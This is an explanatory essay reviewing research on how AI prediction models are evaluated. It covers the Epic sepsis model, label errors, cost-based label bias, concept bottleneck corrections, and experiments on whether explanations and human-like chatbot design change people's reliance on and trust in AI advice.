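Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff about possible sepsis. The model was a weighted sum of features, but Epic kept the details secret. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

Epic had built and checked its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on adults admitted to their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than Epic's figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*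 gives results from elsewhere that range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The gap had other causes besides new patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. A model that predicts billing codes well can still be bad at predicting illness. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alarm that depends on them may come too late to be useful.

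Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a collection of decision trees, trained locally with a clinical definition of sepsis as the label. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, with the old version running silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests of the new version, so this time the outside results support the vendor's figures.

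Epic changed the label, the type of model and the use of local data together, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped most. It does show that a model can improve a great deal at new hospitals without being a large neural network. The sepsis results don't show whether a much larger model could do as well without being fitted to local patients.

The new version still behaves differently from site to site. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each one's cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The cut-off was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's cut-off. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these cut-offs had sepsis. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff who checked every score above the cut-off would have needed 24 to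 69 checks to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

Better models also reach users slowly. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Wrong labels in the test itself

An accuracy figure can mislead even when the test cases come from the right population, because it measures agreement with labels that may be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Their software compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not been trained on that example, and flagged cases where the model predicted a different label with high confidence. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged case, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was reviewed. The researchers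 counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

By this standard, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true figure may be higher, because nobody checked the examples that the software didn't flag. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of doodles. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 test labels failed. The workers agreed on a different answer for 1,428 of them. The other images showed both objects or neither, or left the workers in disagreement, so not all the failed labels were plain mistakes.

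If 6% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that classifies every image correctly scores 94%, while one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes can score 100%. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this. On the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the existing errors in the test sets did not change which models scored highest. But on ImageNet, a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled images would have let an 18-layer network outscore a 50-layer one on the corrected labels. These were image networks from 2021 or earlier, and today's much larger models may behave differently. A hospital with messy records still has good reason to recheck a sample of its test labels before it pays for the model with the highest score.

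### Why random mistakes do less harm

A network can copy only mistakes that follow a pattern, since random ones tend to cancel out. In *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments*, Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues (2024) used artificial data to train a small network to do the job of shifters, the rotating staff at large physics experiments who judge from charts of a detector's readings whether it is working. The network received +1 when its answer matched the shifter's label and −1 when it did not. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random, but the trained network was still right more than 70% of the time.

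The scoring rule explains how the network can be more accurate than its training labels. For any type of chart, the true answer matches the label 70% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while the false answer loses an average of 0.4. Over many examples, the network therefore scores highest by always giving the true answer, even though 30% of the labels are wrong.

If every shifter mistakes a particular fault for normal operation, the true answer loses a point every time, and the network learns the mistake. Collecting more labels from the same people only reinforces it. Jullian Parra and colleagues expect such biases to be the main difficulty in a real experiment. They suggest building a reference chart of what the shifters treat as normal and having detector experts check it from time to time.

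Their network also kept learning while in use. Halfway through a run, the researchers changed what a normal chart looked like. Accuracy fell, then recovered as new labels arrived. In another version, a second network controlled when to request a label from a person. It made most requests at the start and just after the change, when a person's help is most useful. However, the labels in this test were always correct, and the data were much simpler than a real detector's.

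### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a systematic label error in a commercial model that helps to choose American patients for a programme of extra care. The programme is meant for people with complex health needs, but the model was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

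The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost correctly will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

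Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kinds of data with different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

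Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict, but the differences were modest. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubled from one model to another. A developer comparing the models on overall accuracy could reasonably have chosen any of them without seeing how the choice would affect patients.

The paper's most quoted estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients above the automatic cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from swapping healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This requires knowing how ill every patient turned out to be, so the lower figure in the table, 26.7%, is a better guide to what a new label can achieve in practice.

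The hospital asked doctors to consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have given 26.9%. The doctors' review reduced the bias far less than a better label could have.

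The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This fix did not require a new type of model, but a hospital that had bought the finished product could not have made the change on its own.

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* calls this "label choice bias" and describes it as far more common than the more familiar problem of a model predicting its target less accurately for one group. Interpretable models can have it too. The short rule list that Rudin recommends over COMPAS predicts arrest, which depends partly on where the police look. Reading the list doesn't reveal how many offences went unrecorded.

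### Correcting a concept instead of an answer

Changing the label takes a developer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) offers users a more immediate kind of control, by making the network commit to facts that a person can check before it gives an answer. It works in three steps:

1. The network predicts a set of concepts that people have named, such as whether an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the lung.
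2. A second part of the model computes the answer from those concept values alone.
3. A person who sees a wrong value can replace it, and the second part computes the answer again.

Suppose the second part of a pneumonia model computes s = 4 × (cloudy patch) + 1 × (fluid around the lung) − 2 and converts s into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The network gives the patch a value of 0.1 and the fluid 0.6, so s is −1 and the probability is 27%. A radiologist who clearly sees the patch changes its value to 1, which raises s to 2.6 and the probability to 93%. The model combines the radiologist's observation with its own estimate of the fluid, whereas a radiologist who overrules an ordinary classifier replaces its answer.

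In a test on knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in grading arthritis from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But some versions of the model that had been about equally accurate before correction responded much less to corrections than others. *Concept Bottleneck Models* concludes that a model's accuracy, on the answers or on the concepts, is not enough to predict how well corrections will work. A hospital that wants this kind of control therefore has to test the effect of corrections directly.

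One cause of failure is leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries extra information about the answer. For example, the value for "cloudy patch" might be slightly higher whenever the film comes from a portable scanner. The model can then use this shortcut despite the bottleneck, and a radiologist who overwrites the value also erases information that the model's second part had learned to use. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits how much information the concepts can carry. With this penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

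Even accurate corrections can turn a model's right answers into wrong ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers raised the value of every concept that the labels listed as present in an image. On ImageNet, this increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, fixing 41% of the errors but making 2.7% of the right answers wrong. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, but a larger share of right answers became wrong. For every 100 photographs, the corrections fixed about 14 answers and made about 8 right answers wrong.

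### Corrections in plain language

Concepts can also be ordinary text. The models in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describe an image in a caption, and a separate classifier identifies the object from the caption. A person can correct the model by editing the caption. To test this, the researchers took images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong and added one phrase typical of the right class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points across the datasets.

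That is a large gain for one phrase, but the researchers chose the phrase by looking up the correct answer. On the flower dataset, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%, so the model still got more than a quarter of these difficult flowers wrong. The 2026 bottleneck experiments all took their corrections from existing labels in this way. Real users will sometimes supply a false concept or fail to notice a wrong one, so their gains will probably be smaller.

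Most of these corrections apply to a single image, as when a radiologist overrules a classifier. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also describes an edit that could last, which removes the connection between the class "barbershop" and the concept "a sign that says barbershop" by setting it to zero. If the developer keeps that edit, it applies to every later photograph, including those of real barbershops where the sign is useful evidence.

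Users can also correct chatbots in plain language, but an ordinary chatbot has no bottleneck, so no separate part of the model has to use an instruction such as "remember that I have kidney disease". The gains from editing captions are therefore weak evidence of how reliably a chatbot will follow an instruction.

A fair test would need to run each question several times and check whether the instruction changes the answers it should, leaves other answers alone, and still works many messages later. Users can try a small version themselves. Late in a long conversation, someone with kidney disease could ask about a painkiller that is unsafe for them, without mentioning the disease again, and see whether the reply takes it into account. It would help to look up the right answer beforehand, because a reply that doesn't follow the instruction may sound just as confident as one that does.

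## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

People have to notice that a model is wrong before they can correct it, and developers hope that explanations will help them notice. To test this, researchers compare people who decide alone, people who see the AI's advice, and people who see the same advice with an explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference between the two groups that get advice. Comparing explained advice with no advice would also include the effect of the advice itself.

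Experimenters also have to score right and wrong advice separately. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on a share *a* of them, and an explanation makes people *p* percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whatever it advises. They gain *p* points when the advice is right and lose *p* points when it is wrong, so

change in accuracy = p × a − p × (1 − a) = p × (2a − 1)

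With p = 10, accuracy rises by 6 points if the AI is right 80% of the time, stays the same at 50% and falls by 4 points at 30%. An experimenter who reports only overall accuracy could make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing different test questions.

### Explanations that made all advice more convincing

By 2021 many experiments had reported that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that in almost all of them the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made those people agree with the AI more often would probably have raised their score, and always agreeing would have raised it further.

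Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Workers who judged reviews earned extra for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

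On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI scored alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on this task, where they scored 88%, or on the other two. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a person did not work significantly better than the software's, so crude explanations were probably not the only problem.

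Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were easy to spot. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried a design that showed arguments for both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

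### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of explanations improves this impression. They tested a remedy called cognitive forcing, which comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt a doctor's snap judgement.

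The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by showing how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choices first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

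| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

People working alone were right about half the time on meals the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's advice and explanations got almost none of those meals right. Forcing people to reflect recovered a little under half of that loss. It did not raise overall accuracy, because people also rejected more good advice. Judging from the figures, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

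Forced reflection is still worthwhile in some settings. It raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the advice was right, so people did become more selective about which advice they followed. If half of the advice had been wrong, the same accuracy rates for right and wrong advice would have raised overall accuracy from 40% to 47%. A hospital that has just changed scanners and doesn't yet know how often its classifier fails might reasonably accept the extra effort.

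Every participant who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations themselves did any harm. The three ways of forcing reflection did not differ significantly in their effects.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is a reason not to choose an interface by asking users which one they prefer. With these designs, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement when the AI was wrong. The change for other people, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can add mental load and reduce performance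 or trust.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Buçinca and colleagues attributed over-reliance to mental shortcuts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people also weigh up whether checking is worth the trouble. In a simplified version of their argument, a person who checks always finds the right answer. If the AI is wrong with probability q, a right answer is worth B more than a wrong one, and checking costs an effort worth c, then checking pays when

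q × B > c

An explanation can reduce over-reliance by making the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier explanations often failed because they did not make checking much easier. For example, if an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by giving an estimate for each ingredient, checking the explanation takes about as much work as estimating the calories without the AI.

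In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit, and the path went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves, the path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where following the path was much easier than searching the maze, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy.

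The same path written out as "left, up, right" did not help, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In another version, which only 15 people tried, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero.

People also over-relied on the AI less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, then by the formula, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. With a more accurate AI that is wrong only once in a hundred cases, checking is worth at most half a cent even at the higher rate, so people have less reason to look for the remaining mistakes.

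Higher stakes do not always make people better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose imaginary creatures from images, with advice from an AI that gave no explanations. Those who had more money at risk and read that the disease was life-threatening took longer but followed wrong advice more often. Johnson suggests that the images left people unsure of their own judgement, so under pressure they deferred to the AI. Working harder can solve a maze, but it may not make an ambiguous image any clearer.

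The maze explanations are unusual because they can prove that an answer is correct. If a path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is correct, however the AI found it. By contrast, a coloured patch on a lung scan doesn't prove whether the patient has pneumonia. The simulated explanations were also designed to expose every mistake, which real explanations often don't do.

### Hospital clinicians and a model that judged by age

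A faithful explanation should make a doctor suspicious of a bad model, as in the portable scanner example. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so clinicians can review it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this expectation on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians also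 saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour said in an interview in The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that the team had meant these explanations to be obvious and expected participants to notice them.

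| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | No explanation | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not undo the harm caused by the biased model. Clinicians who saw them were 2.3 percentage points more accurate with that model than clinicians who did not, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, or reduced accuracy slightly further. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses the patients did not have.

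Most of the 4.4-point gain with the standard model came from the predictions. The explanations, shown as heat maps, added only 1.5 points.

Jabbour attributes the failure to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees colour on the collarbones has to know that the colour marks what influenced the model, realise that collarbones are irrelevant to pneumonia, and then discard a prediction that may look reasonable for a frail patient of 85. The participants were not radiologists, and they answered a web survey with no real patient to treat. Specialists might notice more, but many people who would use such a tool on a hospital ward are not specialists.

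### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Written explanations look more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

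Some participants worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model first released in 2023, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation (the standard format), the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with a chain of thought. The researchers left any mistakes GPT-4 made in the output.

| | Standard | List of five | Chain of thought |
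|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain with chains of thought was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw them also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

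The lists misled people the most. When GPT-4's first diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. This is surprising because medical training encourages doctors to compare several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named possibilities feels complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. When the AI supplies the list, doctors may not think of alternatives themselves. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the lists and the chains of thought were similarly long, at roughly 210 and 190 words.

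Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. This fits the comparison with the lists but not the one with the standard output, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with a chain of thought (30.4%) and with the standard output (30.6%). When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw a chain of thought followed the diagnosis at least as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right. Radiologists who were checking the reasoning should have been more hesitant to follow the diagnosis when the reasoning was faulty, unless they had already recognised the disease on the scan.

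### Why the two clinical results differ

The headline gains, 4.4 points for hospital clinicians and 12.2 for radiologists, compare explained advice with no AI. Compared with unexplained advice, the gains are 1.5 and 7.2 points. Part of the remaining difference between the two groups may have nothing to do with explanations.

Jabbour and colleagues varied whether clinicians saw a heat map, but Spitzer and colleagues also changed the advice itself. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra correct case in 20 can raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to 5 percentage points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage over the standard output. The lists were at a bigger disadvantage because their first diagnosis was right in only 13 cases.

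To deal with this, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format, or wrong in every format. The chain of thought then had no significant benefit. They object that this leaves out the cases where AI support made the largest difference. In a regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right, the chain of thought still did better than both other formats. Restricting the cases discards data, so it could miss a real effect. The regression uses all the cases but can't fully adjust for the formats failing on different patients, whose diseases may have been easier or harder to recognise.

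The evidence that step-by-step explanations help radiologists is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the headline number makes it appear. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so chance differences in skill could also have affected the results. A better experiment would show every radiologist the same GPT-4 diagnosis for a given patient and vary only the accompanying text.

If the benefit is real, the most plausible reason is that a radiologist can check some of the text. A chain of thought might mention a mass with a calcified rim, and the radiologist can look for the rim on the scan. This can help even if the text does not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, just as a highlighted path through a maze can be correct however the AI found it. A heat map, by contrast, shows only where to look. The participants also differed: Spitzer's interpret scans for a living and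 had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, while Jabbour's worked in general hospital care and had a median age of 34.

Jabbour and colleagues built a model that repeated one error, while GPT-4's errors varied from patient to patient. A repeated error should be easier to notice, but a clinician who sees only three biased cases has little chance to spot the pattern.

GPT-4 is also far behind current models. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists could become more suitable as models grow more accurate, since radiologists who follow the first diagnosis would then be right more often. Fewer model mistakes would raise the radiologists' scores without making them better at catching the mistakes that remain.

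### Neurosurgeons and dermatologists

Other experiments with doctors have found that adding explanations to AI advice produces small gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of neurosurgeons with 35 readers. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with AI advice, and explanations raised it by a further 0.8 percentage points, to 88.5%.

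Dermatologists gained a little more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged whether 16 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The explanations named features that dermatologists already use to tell the two apart and marked where each one appeared on the lesion. Accuracy, averaged equally over melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7% with explanations, a gain of about half a lesion out of 16. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

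Even this modest gain may not be entirely due to the explanations. The dermatologists judged the lesions first with plain advice and then again with explanations, so some of the improvement could come from taking a second look. A comparison with a group that saw the plain advice twice would have shown how much.

These explanations fit the idea that an explanation should be easy to check. A dermatologist who reads that a lesion has an irregular network of pigment can check the marked region for it. Ud Din and colleagues found a similar pattern across 51 studies of medical images. Several studies linked explanations based on named concepts or similar past cases to better results, including on objective measures. Feature attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, and their effect on decisions was less clear.

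### Explanations that raise trust more than judgement

Doctors tend to like explanations. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, when its outputs came with explanations. The added confidence is an improvement only if it goes to correct diagnoses.

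One way to improve explanations is to let people ask for the ones they want. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged loan applications. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Some had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the AI's prediction. Others could get the same kinds through a chat window, and in one version of the chat a language model wrote the replies.

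People who used the chat understood the system somewhat better and trusted it more than people who used the dashboard. Both groups clearly over-relied on the AI, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which a fluent explanation makes people believe they understand more than they do. The dashboard already let people change the application and see how the prediction responded, much like the repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, but having this tool did not ensure that people used it to question the advice.

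Telling users about a model's weaknesses may do more to calibrate their trust than giving them more reasons to believe it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Everyone saw the same panel with a melanoma score, a reliability score and an attribution map, but the introductions differed. Some people learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output. Only this introduction reliably brought people's trust in individual predictions closer to how well the AI performed.

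The effect was small compared with the differences caused by which 15 lesions people happened to see. Trust also did not become better calibrated as people worked through the cases, which is less surprising given that they were not told which lesions were melanomas. Many users of medical apps are in the same position. The experiment measured people's judgements of the AI, not their own diagnoses, so it does not show whether the warning would improve decisions.

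### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

These experiments are a small part of the research on explanations, which mostly evaluates new methods with technical measures. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases for studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. After screening titles and abstracts, they assessed the full text of 243 papers. They excluded 90 mainly because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations, and kept 51. The search terms already included words for doctors and for surveys or questionnaires, so papers without such an evaluation are probably more common in the field as a whole.

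Many of the 51 studies only asked clinicians for their opinions, and the reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile". The reviewers rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, because one or two unusual participants could change the result. Only 12 of the 51 were published in journals mainly for practising clinicians, so the doctors who use these tools are unlikely to see most of this research.

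A hospital choosing an X-ray classifier will rarely find a trial of that product's explanations. It could run a small one using old films with known diagnoses. Half of its radiologists would see only the classifier's output, and the other half would also see the explanation. The test should include plenty of films that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier with 95% accuracy would misread only about five films in a random set of 100, too few to show whether the explanation helps radiologists catch its mistakes.

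## Experiments on whether human-like design raises trust

A chatbot can win trust without explaining anything, because it can seem human. ELIZA's users credited a simple script with insight, and today's chatbots add names, voices and a sympathetic tone. Many researchers expect these features to make people trust chatbots more than they should. Their hypothesis has four steps:

1. A human cue, such as a name, a voice, a warm tone or the word "I", makes the system seem more like a person.
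2. The user infers that the system has competence (it knows the subject) or goodwill (it wants to help).
3. These beliefs raise the user's trust, and the user relies on the system more.
4. The cue has not made the system any more competent or benevolent, so the added trust is misplaced.

An experiment can confirm one step from human-like design to trust without showing whether the others hold. For example, people may find a chatbot more human without trusting it more.

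The hypothesis that human-like design raises trust grew out of research in the 1990s by Clifford Nass and colleagues, who argued that computers are social actors. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as the proposal that users attribute human characteristics to computers when interacting with them. In one of Nass's experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when the computer itself asked for the rating, as if they were sparing its feelings. The participants knew that computers have no feelings, so Nass regarded such reactions as automatic. Automatic politeness might therefore affect how people treat a machine without affecting how much they would rely on it.

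In 2014 Waytz and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether human-like design raises trust. Some participants drove an ordinary car, some rode in a self-driving car, and some rode in a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. Trust was highest in the car with the human features, on questionnaires and on behavioural and physiological measures. Those features were all added together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The result also may not apply to chatbots, because a car has one narrow job and a chatbot answers questions on which its reliability varies widely.

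### Money entrusted to a chatbot

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test with chatbots, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In two experiments, 3,500 people in ten countries chatted live with GPT-4o in their own languages.

In the first experiment, 1,100 people across all ten countries talked with the chatbot for a few minutes about everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These shares are rough because a language model sorted the answers into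 categories on which two human coders had often disagreed. Still, the contrast suggests that asking people directly can elicit beliefs about a machine's mind that they would not volunteer.

The second experiment tested cause and effect on 2,400 people in six countries. Each person talked to one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined two kinds of change:

- Design: the human-like version had a name such as Alex, an emoji of a person, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery.
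- Sociability: the sociable version expressed empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

All participants knew they were talking to a language model. On a five-point scale, the human-like design alone raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.20, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. The two combined raised these ratings by 0.39, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change significantly.

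People also sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The human-like version wrote more too, without being instructed to, so each side may have prompted the other to write more.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and asked how many they wanted to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. A participant who sent x points and got y back finished with

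100 − x + y

so sending points paid off only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. This is much better evidence against an effect than a small experiment that fails to find one.

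The game tests only one kind of trust, though, which is whether people expect generosity. The instructions gave them a reason not to, because they described the chatbot as motivated to maximise its own points, and a player with that aim returns nothing in a single round. A friendly manner would have had to outweigh this warning to make any difference.

Self-reported trust did not rise overall either, but the results differed by country. In Brazil, people said they trusted the AI more when it was more human-like. In Japan, the human-like design without the added sociability lowered self-reported trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on culture and that rules for human-like AI should too.

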